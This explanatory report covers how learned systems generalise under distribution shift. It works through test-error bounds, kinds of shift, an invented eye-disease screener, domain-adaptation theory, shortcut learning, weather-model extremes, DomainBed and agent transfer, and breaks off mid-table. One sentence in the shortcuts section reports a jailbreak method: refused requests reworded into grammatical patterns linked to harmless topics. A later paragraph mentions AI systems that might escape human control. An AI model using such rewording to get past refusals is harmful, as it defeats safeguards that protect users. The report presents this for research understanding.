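# Using learned systems in unfamiliar domains: generalisation, repeated testing and acceptable error

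## Familiar and unfamiliar domains: the basic ideas

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire their behaviour from examples. A programmer who wants to filter junk mail could write the rules by hand. They could also collect several thousand messages, mark each one as junk or not, and let an algorithm find a rule that reproduces the marks. The resulting filter is a learned system. Its users mainly need it to sort new messages correctly. Generalisation is the ability to do well on such cases, which are outside the training examples.

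Much of the theory of generalisation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, but people often use a system in a different setting from the one it was built for. For example, a call centre might use a speech recogniser built on radio broadcasts, or one hospital might use a diagnostic program from another. A domain is a setting that supplies a system's cases, with its own mix of inputs and its own relation between inputs and right answers. The source domain supplied the training data, and the target domain is where people will use the system. Performance is often worse in the target domain. Whether the drop matters depends partly on things outside the system, such as who catches its mistakes and how serious they are.

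### Learning from examples, and testing on held-out ones

Seldin's (2025) textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, treats learning as selection. A learner starts with a set of candidate rules, measures each on examples with known answers, and keeps one that does well. In one example, the task is to predict from a student's average homework grade whether the student will pass the final exam. The candidates are cut-off grades, and the algorithm tries each one on last year's students and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. The same logic applies to neural networks, though the set of candidates is vastly larger.

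However, the winning rule's error rate on the sampled students tends to understate its error rate on new ones, because the rule was chosen for suiting those particular students, which it did partly by luck. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. If enough poor archers try, one of them will probably hit the bullseye and be picked. In an extreme case, a learner tries to predict from student numbers whether birthdays fall on odd or even days. It can memorise every student in its sample and make no errors there, but it can only guess about the rest. If the sample covers at most half the students, its error rate over all students will be at least a quarter on average.

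The remedy is to hold some examples back until the learner has settled on a rule. Anyone could swap a held-out case for a future case without changing the rule, so the average error on held-out cases is an unbiased estimate of the average error to come. What remains is sampling noise, as with a coin that somebody tosses a limited number of times. Hoeffding's inequality puts a limit on that noise. For n independent test cases, the gap between measured and true accuracy is smaller than

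√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Take 2,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, which corresponds to 95% confidence. Then ln 40 is about 3.69, dividing by 4,000 gives 0.00092, and the square root is 0.030. A system that gets 1,900 of the 2,000 cases right has a measured accuracy of 95%, and its true accuracy lies between roughly 92% and 98%. The confidence attaches to the procedure: if many teams each drew their own 2,000 cases, at least 95% of them could expect to land within 3 points of the truth. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

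The formula does not depend on the system's design, so a single cut-off grade and a network with a billion parameters get the same 3-point margin. The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) fixes a classifier, treats its errors on independent cases as independent draws with a common mean, and applies Hoeffding's inequality. The margin is also cautious. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes the bound as extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, and for a system with 95% accuracy the ordinary normal approximation gives a margin of about 1 point. Rare errors need a separate sample-size calculation.

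The guarantee rests on conditions that are easy to break without noticing. One is that the cases must be independent. Suppose the 2,000 cases are photographs of both eyes of 1,000 patients, and the system is always right about both of a patient's eyes or wrong about both. The test then has only 1,000 independent cases, and the margin widens to 4.3 points. Cross-validation has a related problem. In this method, a team splits its data into several parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. The training sets overlap, so the scores depend on one another. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) shows that splitting the data into more parts need not add evidence when this dependence is strong.

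The testers must also have chosen the rule without looking at the test cases. If a team tries 100 candidates on the same 2,000 cases and keeps the best, the limit has to hold for all 100 at once. Seldin's formula for this situation raises the upper limit on the error rate from 2.7 to 4.4 percentage points above the measured rate. The increase is modest, but the formula covers only candidates that the team fixed in advance. If the team uses the last result to design its next candidate, it needs fresh data. Seldin considers many popular public datasets heavily overfitted because research groups try method after method on them and publish the ones that do best.

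Finally, future cases must come from the same distribution as the test cases. Seldin's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter. Testing it on a million newspaper articles would shrink the margin around its measured performance to 0.14 points, but would not show how well it handles Twitter.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A case is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. This is a joint distribution over inputs and correct answers, so *Shift Happens* (2021) defines a shift as any change in it. Later researchers usually use the classification from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), which has three named kinds of shift and a category for all others.

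In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, suppose a phone app learns to name garden plants from photographs taken in summer daylight, and its owner then uses it on a winter evening. The correct names are the same, but few of the training photographs were dark. This wouldn't matter if the app had learned a rule that was correct for every possible picture, but real rules fit well where there were many similar training examples and are often poor elsewhere.

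Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while the cases that share an answer look the same as before. For example, a program that classifies hair colour might be moved from Italy to Norway. Blond hair looks the same in both countries but is more common in Norway. Label shift is also called prior probability shift and, in medicine, prevalence shift.

In concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. For example, if a school raises its pass mark from 50 to 60, some homework grades that used to predict a pass now predict a fail. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) illustrates concept shift with a similar change of threshold, and concludes that any remedy must include further learning, possibly with newly labelled examples. That seems right, because last year's results contain no information about the new pass mark.

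Whether label shift or covariate shift is the better description often depends on whether the labels cause the inputs or the inputs cause the labels. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends label shift for medical diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. When a disease becomes rarer, the patients who have it still show the same symptoms. Label shift still holds after the inputs are simplified, but covariate shift may not, as *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows. For example, if leaf shape and colour together determine a plant's name in every season, a program that uses only colour may need to match green to one plant in summer and another in winter, even though the relation between shape, colour and name has not changed.

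A system can also cause the shift. Seldin describes a program that predicts congestion on network links. Once operators use its predictions to reroute traffic, those predictions no longer hold.

### An eye-disease screener

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A screener checks a photograph of a patient's retina for signs of a disease and either raises an alarm or does not. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning that it raises an alarm for 90 of every 100 patients who have the disease. Its specificity is 95%, meaning that it raises no alarm for 95 of every 100 patients who do not have the disease. Its developers trained and tested it at a hospital clinic where 10% of patients have the disease. A community clinic where 2% of patients have the disease now wants to use it.

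| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital clinic | Community clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 94.9% |

Two in three of the model's alarms are correct at the hospital, but only about one in four are correct at the community clinic. The model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both places, but a larger share of the clinic's patients are healthy, and all false alarms come from healthy patients. Overall accuracy is slightly higher at the clinic, so a manager who watched only that figure would miss the problem. The specialists who receive the referrals would notice it within days.

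Bayes' theorem gives the same result in one step. An alarm is 18 times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one (90% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of disease by 18. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 49 become 18 to 49. If the clinic knows its own rate of disease, it can recalculate the probability of disease after an alarm without retraining the system. *Shift Happens* sets out this kind of adjustment for classifiers in general. The adjustment is sound only under pure label shift. If the community clinic has a cheaper camera, or its patients come at an earlier stage with fainter signs, the 90% and 95% figures may no longer hold.

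Concept shift can affect the screener too, if eye doctors change how they distinguish a harmless change in the retina from a disease that needs treatment. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a similar example from radiology, in which doctors might have labelled hazy patches on chest X-rays as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label them as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

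### New cases and new domains

A patient who comes to the hospital clinic tomorrow is a new case. The training data contain no photograph of her retina, which may look unusual. She still belongs to the known domain because she comes from the same process that supplied the training patients. The held-out test measures how well the system performs across many such patients, so it can't guarantee a correct result for her in particular.

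If the community clinic differs from the hospital only in prevalence, any single photograph from the clinic could have come from the hospital. Nobody can estimate prevalence from one photograph. Whether a domain is familiar therefore depends on the whole stream of cases, and examining individual cases may not be enough to tell.

It is at least possible to state the boundary for a screener with one documented training set. This is harder for language models, which learn from enormous collections of text. One commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* reports having asked researchers for a couple of years how to tell what is inside such a model's distribution, without finding a good answer.

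### What sets the difficulty

Distance from the training data is the obvious factor in a system's error on a new domain, and formal bounds on that error include a term for it. Only cases the system will actually receive count towards this distance, so an eye clinic can ignore how the screener behaves on photographs of cats.

The second factor is the number of correctable trials. A trial is one test of the system on one case, from which its developers can learn. It is correctable if they can still repair the system and try again after a failure. Seldin contrasts batch learning, which releases a finished rule into the world, with online learning, which collects data, analyses them and acts on them in a continuous loop. Correctable trials make this loop possible, but developers can learn from a trial only if somebody can find out the right answer.

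The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates these two factors in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, where the stakes are far higher. He considers AI systems that might one day be able to escape human control. Their developers would have to rely on the systems behaving well in dangerous situations after testing them only in safe ones, and could not try again after a disaster. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". He does not think it is inherently hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance, and engineers did land people on the Moon. Both cases had years of indirect evidence behind them, which may be why they are reassuring. Carlsmith also lists what makes advanced AI harder, including the difficulty of judging whether behaviour was good even in the safe tests.

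Error tolerance, the third factor, is the rate and severity of errors that users can accept in a given use. In Seldin's example, a fire alarm is installed in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, and calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000 kroner, so one missed fire costs as much as 1,500 needless calls. With the same alarm and the same fires, a missed fire in a house worth 10,000,000 kroner costs as much as 5,000 needless calls.

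These factors can combine in quite different ways. Suppose that a children's hospital abroad adopts the screener, which was trained only on adults, and uses it with a hand-held camera. This is far from the source domain, and sensitivity might fall from 90% to 60%. But a specialist examines every child the same morning and uses the alarms only to decide whom to see first, so a missed child waits an extra hour. At 50 children a day, five days a week, the developers have 2,000 photographs with right answers after eight weeks, which is enough for a held-out test in the new domain with a 3-point margin.

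Now suppose that the original hospital opens a branch across town with the same camera, the same kind of patient and the same 10% rate of disease, so there is no distribution shift. The branch has no specialist, however. Patients with an alarm see a specialist elsewhere within days, who identifies any false alarms. Misses are discovered only at the next routine appointment, two years later, by which point some patients with the disease will have lost their sight. The screener performs exactly as its test predicted, missing ten patients in every thousand. Better generalisation would not help those ten, but having a second reader check the patients without an alarm might.

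## Establishing how the new domain differs, and why error rises there

A team that wants to use a system in a new domain usually knows the system's error rate in the old one. It can often also collect cases from the new domain, but without the right answers, which take experts time to supply. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) derives an upper limit on error in the new domain. The limit has three terms, and the team can estimate only two of them from the known error rate and the unlabelled cases.

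### A ceiling on the target error

The result covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email is junk. A learning algorithm picks its rule from a set of candidates, H, and every candidate h obeys

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ

The source error is the share of source cases that h gets wrong. The HΔH-divergence, d, measures how far apart the two domains' inputs are, and λ is the error of the best single rule for both domains together.

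The divergence d measures how much the rate of disagreement between two candidate rules can change from source to target. Two rules might disagree on 5% of source cases and 20% of target cases, a gap of 15 percentage points. The largest such gap across all pairs is half of d. Differences between the domains that don't change how often any two candidates disagree therefore add nothing to d. The term λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single candidate achieves. If λ is large, no rule in H does well in both domains, and training on source data alone can't be expected to produce a good rule for the target.

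*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that learned from someone's work mailbox and must then sort the same person's private mail. Suppose the filter gets 3% of work mail wrong and half the divergence between the mailboxes is 0.15. If the best rule for both mailboxes gets 1% of work mail and 3% of private mail wrong, λ is 0.04. The upper limit on the filter's error on private mail is then 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.22.

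The proof compares the filter with that best rule. On work mail, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which is at most 4% of messages. On private mail, they can disagree on at most 19% of messages, 15 percentage points more. The filter can be wrong about a private message only if it disagrees with the best rule or the best rule is also wrong, and the best rule's errors add at most another 3 points.

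The 22% is a ceiling, and the filter's real error on private mail could be far lower, say 2%, because the pair of rules with the largest gap may have nothing to do with the filter. None of the ceiling's terms is negative, so it never drops below the source error, although the real error sometimes does. For example, when the retinal screener moves to a clinic that differs only in prevalence, its error falls from 5.5% to 5.1%.

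The team can measure the source error on held-out source cases. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell the two domains apart, without needing the right answer for any case. If this classifier mistakes 40% of work emails for private ones and 45% of private emails for work ones, the estimate of half the divergence is 1 − 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.15. This estimate can be too low, partly because finding the best possible classifier is computationally infeasible, so a ceiling calculated from it may also be too low.

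The full formula also adds a correction for the limited number of unlabelled cases. For linear rules that use 1,600 words and word pairs, with 5,000 unlabelled texts from each domain and 95% confidence, the correction alone is about 9.7, whereas an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the correction to 0.05 would take about 420 million texts from each domain.

The theory is more useful for comparing domains. Ben-David and colleagues trained rules of this size to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, using reviews of other products as source domains and clothing reviews as the target. Error on the clothing reviews was higher when the source domain was more distant. But for books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, so the theory's upper limit on error was higher than the error rate of a coin toss.

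Estimating λ requires target labels. The researchers ignored λ for the reviews because they thought one rule, counting positive words as positive and negative words as negative, would probably work well for all products. They add that a team with enough target labels to measure λ accurately would not need to adapt a source rule.

### Why unlabelled cases cannot guarantee success

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can guarantee success without both a small divergence (similar inputs) and a small λ (a good shared rule), even under covariate shift, where the right answer for any given input stays the same. Together, these two conditions are enough for learning to succeed. If only one is guaranteed, then for any algorithm, and any number of labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, there is a target domain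 that meets that condition and covariate shift, but in which the algorithm has at least an even chance of getting at least half the cases wrong.

One of their counterexamples uses only twelve positions on a line, numbered 0 to 11. The source cases are at the odd positions, where the right answer is always no, and the target cases are at the even positions, where it is always yes. Each candidate rule gives yes below a cut-off and no at or above it.

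The relation between inputs and answers is unchanged, because no position has one answer in the source and another in the target. The divergence between the two domains' inputs is also small. Two cut-off rules disagree only on the stretch between their cut-offs, and odd and even positions alternate, so any stretch contains at most one more of one sort than of the other. Half the divergence is therefore 1/6 with six positions per domain, and would be 1/1,000 with a thousand.

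In the example, no rule works well in both domains. A learner sees the answer no at every odd position, so it can answer no everywhere. It then makes no errors in the source domain and is wrong about every target case. The best cut-off for both domains together has a combined error of 5/6. The ceiling on target error is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, which equals the actual error in this case.

A different algorithm would do no better. A second world could have the same source domain and the same target inputs, but with "no" as the right answer at even positions. The learner would receive identical data in both worlds. Any answer it gave at an even position would be right in one world and wrong in the other, so its two target error rates would add up to 1, and at least one would be a half or more.

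The alternating positions are contrived, but an unchanged relation between inputs and answers is a weak condition in real problems too. Two photographs of retinas practically never match pixel for pixel. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that when the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, almost any pattern of answers is consistent with covariate shift.

The other theorem covers inputs that are far apart. Suppose source cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is yes except between 0.85 and 0.95. All target cases are above 0.95. The best cut-off for the source is 0.85, which gives an error of 5% there but answers no to every target case. A common remedy is to give more weight to the source cases that resemble the target, which leads to the answer yes for every target case. This reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target answers are all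 yes, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are all no. The training data don't show which of these is true, even though some cut-off has a combined error of 10% or less either way. Source and target cases can alternate above 0.95, as in the previous example, so that under either possibility the relation between input and answer is the same in the source and the target.

Later work found similar obstacles. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases needed to adapt to a new domain grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, though most of these cases can be unlabelled. A popular approach is to train a neural network to represent both domains in the same way, which reduces the measured distance between them. In *On Learning Invariant Representation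 for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a case in which the network does this and the error in the source domain is small, but the system can still fail in the target domain.

These are worst cases, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues accept that people, animals and machines clearly adapt to new domains. But a team that wants a guarantee needs either target labels or some knowledge of how the two domains are related, because unlabelled cases alone are not enough.

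### Shortcuts and underspecification

In the twelve-position example, the rules "always no" and "no at odd positions, yes at even ones" give the same answer for every source case and opposite answers for every target case. With real training data, too, many rules fit the source data and pass the held-out test about equally well but give different answers elsewhere. Researchers call this underspecification. A shortcut is one of these rules that relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the source domain.

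In 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues published an early demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% of images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. A network could tell which institution an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, and the institution alone was a good guide to the diagnosis.

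The researchers scored their pneumonia detector by how often it ranked an image with pneumonia above one without. It scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. To find out why, they built training sets that differed only in how far apart the two institutions' pneumonia rates were. Training with a tenfold difference in rates improved the score on held-out images from those institutions but not on images from Indiana.

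McCoy, Min and Linzen measured underspecification in 2019, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only random details such as the order of the examples. On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Choosing the copy with the best standard score would have been little better than choosing at random.

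Much larger language models also take shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that models associate grammatical patterns with topics. A model that has learned from many questions like "Where is Paris located?" may answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with a similar grammatical pattern. The researchers found such associations in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They also got some models to answer requests that the models would normally refuse, by rewording the requests in a grammatical pattern associated with a harmless topic.

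### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A system can also fail because the target cases are more extreme than anything it learned from. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025). They trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that learns to forecast from past weather, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. For another, they removed every cyclone in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest three of five categories. For two more, they removed those storms from only one ocean basin, the North Atlantic for one version and the western Pacific for the other.

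All the versions forecast global weather about equally well. But the version trained without any strong cyclones could not extrapolate from weaker storms to accurately forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The versions trained without strong storms from one basin kept some skill there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms in other basins.

The global scores are equal because cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, as Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues note in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). Even a complete failure on cyclones would barely change an average over the whole planet.

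Sun, Hassanzadeh and other colleagues later studied the record rainfall in Dubai in April 2024, which was about twice the highest in the region's training data. GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, forecast it accurately eight days ahead. The researchers attributed this to comparable storms from other parts of the world in the training data, and again found no evidence of extrapolation from weaker ones. A description of a new domain should therefore list events that are missing only from the local training data separately from those missing from all of it.

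Chalumeau and colleagues tested three newer models, which forecast a range of possible outcomes, on 178 cyclones against the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In 2025 the best of the three, FGN, forecast location better for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. However, its peak winds tended to be too weak, while the average bias of the physics-based forecasts stayed below 10%. One likely influence is that the learned models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that understates cyclone winds. Further training on the Centre's operational data did not remove the bias.

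These models had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success doesn't contradict the FourCastNet experiment, but it does make a single verdict on "extremes" too coarse. A forecast can be good enough for deciding which stretch of coast to evacuate but too weak on wind speed for judging which buildings will stand. Which model is better can also depend on the measure. GenCast and FourCastNet 3 had very similar global scores. Around cyclones, GenCast scored better overall, but FourCastNet 3 had a smaller average bias in peak winds for about the first six days.

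### What it takes to cope with many shifts

A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment can adjust her assessments on the first day if she knows how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Richens and Everitt (2024) use this example in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* to illustrate their theorem that any decision-maker must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it does well under a large enough set of domain shifts.

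A causal model contains a diagram of which variables influence which, and the probabilities for each influence. One can use it to calculate which things usually occur together and what would happen if somebody intervened, for instance by curing a disease. In the theorem, "doing well" means having low regret, where regret is the gap between the average result of the decision-maker's choices and the best possible average result.

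The proof relies on decisions under different shifts revealing the probabilities behind them. Suppose a doctor should put a patient on the urgent list whenever the chance of disease is above 50%. An observer wants to know p, the ordinary rate of disease, but can see only the doctor's decisions. She describes a series of imaginary wards to the doctor. In each ward, an intervention gives the disease to a different fraction q of patients and leaves the others as they were, so the chance of disease is q + (1 − q)p. If the doctor starts listing patients as urgent at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. A slightly imperfect doctor might switch anywhere between 0.36 and 0.39, which would put p between about 0.18 and 0.22.

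With enough different interventions, Richens and Everitt recover the diagram and probabilities for everything that influences the outcome. If regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the diagram may omit some weak influences. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

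The theorem assumes that the decision does not change the part of the environment that determines the outcome, so it covers diagnosis better than treatment. It also assumes that at least some shifts change which decision is best. The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions that require finely tuned probabilities. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it to decisions that do affect the environment.

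The most demanding assumption concerns the range of shifts. The decision-maker must have low regret under every intervention that changes a variable without regard to the others, and under every mixture of such interventions. Few systems, if any, have shown anything like this. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would still require some causal knowledge, though less of it. Some common changes, such as a clinic selecting its patients differently, don't naturally fit their definition of an intervention.

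The theorem establishes that an observer could reconstruct a causal model from a system's decisions, but the system need not store anything like a diagram. Nor does the theorem imply that ordinary training produces such a model. A system needs the direction of causation to handle both covariate shift and label shift, and data on symptoms and diseases may not reveal it.

There is some evidence that networks can learn more than surface patterns. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had formed an internal representation of the board. When the experimenters altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. But Othello has fixed rules and a small board, so the result may not carry over to a more complex setting such as a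 clinic.

### Listing the differences for the screener

The screener has no causal model of the clinic and no information about what has changed. The team that wants to use it can supply some of that knowledge. They can start by following a case from its origin to its right answer in each domain and writing down what differs. For the retinal screener, the list might look like this.

| Step | Hospital clinic | Community clinic | Possible effect |
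|---|---|---|---|
| Patients arrive | Doctors refer them; 10% have the disease | They come for routine checks; 2% have the disease | Lower prevalence, earlier disease with fainter signs |
| Staff take the photograph | A specialist photographer, an expensive camera | A nurse, a cheaper camera | Different mix of inputs, less visible detail |
| Someone decides the right answer | A specialist examines the patient | A specialist looks only at the photograph | Different answers in borderline cases |

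The camera deserves particular attention. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes the same problem with MRI scanners, whose images vary with the manufacturer, the calibration and the way staff take the scan. The team can then check the list in four steps.

1. Train a classifier to tell the clinics apart. The team collects 1,000 unlabelled photographs from each clinic, trains on half of them and tests on the rest. If only prevalence differs, the share of any type of photograph can differ by at most 8 points between the clinics (10% minus 2%), so no classifier can be right more than 54% of the time on average. A result of 85% would mean that something else differs too. The team can then reduce all photographs to the same resolution and repeat the test, to see how much of the difference comes from the camera. A result near 50% would be less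 informative. Redko and colleagues show two sets of data that a linear classifier fails to separate and a more flexible one separates fairly well.

2. Ask whether one rule could serve both clinics. An eye specialist grades a mixed pile of photographs without knowing where each came from, and the team compares her grades with full examinations of the same patients. If she does well on both clinics' photographs, a good shared rule probably exists. If she can't see the signs in the cheaper photographs, more training on hospital photographs won't help, and the clinic should consider a better camera.

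3. Look for shortcuts. Suppose the hospital photographs its urgent cases with a second camera that leaves a small notch at the edge of the picture. The notch accompanies disease at the hospital and is absent at the clinic. The team can cover the edges of held-out hospital photographs and count how many alarms change.

4. Compare the definitions of a right answer. Two specialists can grade the same 50 borderline patients, one by examination and one by photograph. If they often disagree, part of the screener's apparent error at the clinic will come from the change of standard.

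These checks would not rule out earlier-stage disease as a reason for the higher error. The team can't tell from unlabelled photographs whether the screener misses the fainter signs, so it will need correct diagnoses for some of the clinic's own patients.

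## Choosing and training a system when the new domain is not known in advance

The screener's team could collect photographs at the clinic it was preparing for, but many developers don't know in advance where their system will be used. A company that sells the screener has to finish it before most of its customers have signed up, and the makers of a household robot will never see most of the homes it works in. Such developers can't measure how the target domain differs, but they can decide what the system learns from, how it learns, and which version to release.

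### Ways to prepare for an unknown domain

One option is broad pretraining. Developers train a large network on a very large general dataset, or start with a network that someone else has trained this way, and then adapt it to their task with a smaller dataset. A network that has already learned about edges and textures from millions of ordinary photographs doesn't have to learn about them from images taken by one hospital's camera.

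Developers can also train on many varied domains. If a notch at the edge of the picture appears with disease in one hospital and with health in another, a rule that relies on the notch makes mistakes during training, so training weakens it. But variety alone is not enough. The pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues studied was trained on data from two institutions, and the difference between their pneumonia rates gave it a shortcut.

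Developers can add variety more easily by randomising features that shouldn't matter, which researchers call data augmentation or, in simulators, domain randomisation. The screener's developers could randomly change the brightness and colour of each photograph, so that no particular camera's colours predict disease. But they need to know which features are irrelevant. Heavy blur would imitate a cheap camera, but it would also erase the small spots of blood that reveal the disease.

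Domain-generalisation algorithms look for patterns that hold in every training domain. They usually need a record of which domain each example came from. For example, in Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits, the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). A random quarter of the digits are mislabelled, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time in every domain. Each digit is also coloured red or green. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and only 10% in the last, where the link is reversed.

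A learner trained on equal amounts of data from the two domains where colour is right 90% and 80% of the time gets 85% right by colour and 75% by shape. Ordinary training therefore favours colour, but a rule based on colour alone gets only 10% right in the reversed domain. The training data contain a clue that colour may be unreliable elsewhere, because its reliability differs between the two training domains while that of shape stays the same.

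Invariant risk minimisation looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. Domain-adversarial training adds a second network that predicts the domain from the main network's internal features, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail. Group distributionally robust optimisation gives extra weight to the training domains with the highest error.

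Each method depends on an assumption about the unknown domain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that invariant learning needs stable patterns that carry over to the target domain, and that robust optimisation needs designers to specify a range of shifts beforehand. Augmentation can't add knowledge that nobody had at training time.

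### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of domain-generalisation algorithms but tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and used it to compare eight of the algorithms with ordinary training, which pools all the examples and minimises the average error.

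The researchers used seven image datasets, each with several domains. One of them, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. For each hidden domain, they tried every algorithm with 20 random choices of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

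Ordinary training matched or beat the specialised algorithms. It also beat the best published results on several datasets, with 85.7% accuracy against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects. The comparison with published results somewhat favours ordinary training, because DomainBed used a larger network than most earlier work on PACS and randomised the cropping and colours of the images. However, all the algorithms tested in DomainBed had these advantages. Some of the gains attributed to specialised algorithms in earlier papers may have come from better tuning.

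Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings. A team can pool held-out examples from all its training domains and keep the version with the highest accuracy, which makes sense if the new domain will resemble the old ones. It can also leave out each training domain in turn, train on the others, and choose the settings with the best average score on the omitted domains. This method treats the training domains as a sample from a larger population of domains. If the team chooses settings by their score in the target domain, that score is not a valid test of performance in an unknown domain.

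Suppose the screener's developers have photographs from four hospitals and two candidate versions. The error rates might look like this.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled held-out photographs | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Hospital A left out | 6% | 7% |
| Hospital B left out | 7% | 7% |
| Hospital C left out | 6% | 8% |
| Hospital D left out | 17% | 10% |
| Average with one hospital left out | 9.0% | 8.0% |

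Version 1 scores higher on the pooled test, but version 2 does better on average at hospitals it wasn't trained on. Version 2's advantage comes entirely from hospital D, which has the cheapest camera. If most future customers will have cheap cameras, version 2 is the better choice. Otherwise the evidence is weak, because the developers have data from only four hospitals, however many photographs each one supplies.

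Some later papers claim larger gains for their algorithms than those in DomainBed. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists results on Colored MNIST for ordinary training and 13 other algorithms. In the domain with reversed colours, all 14 scored between 20.3% and 27.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, while the paper's own method scored 59.9%. The improvement is large, but it was reported by the method's inventors, on an artificial dataset whose main difficulty is a single misleading feature.

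### Agents trained in one environment and tested in others

An agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and training makes the actions from its more successful attempts more likely. Practice environments are expensive to build, so developers can afford only a few and need to know which ones will improve the agent's performance in other domains.

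*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the other three. In ALFWorld the agent does household chores, in WebShop it finds a product that matches a request, in Sokoban it pushes a box across a grid, and in SciWorld it carries out laboratory experiments. The agent used the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

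At first the model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so training elsewhere could hardly have lowered its success rates there. The researchers therefore prepared two starting versions. One was briefly trained with reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other went through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which it learned from expert demonstrations in SciWorld and from records of attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives the mid-trained version's success rates before and after reinforcement learning in each environment.

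| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting version) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
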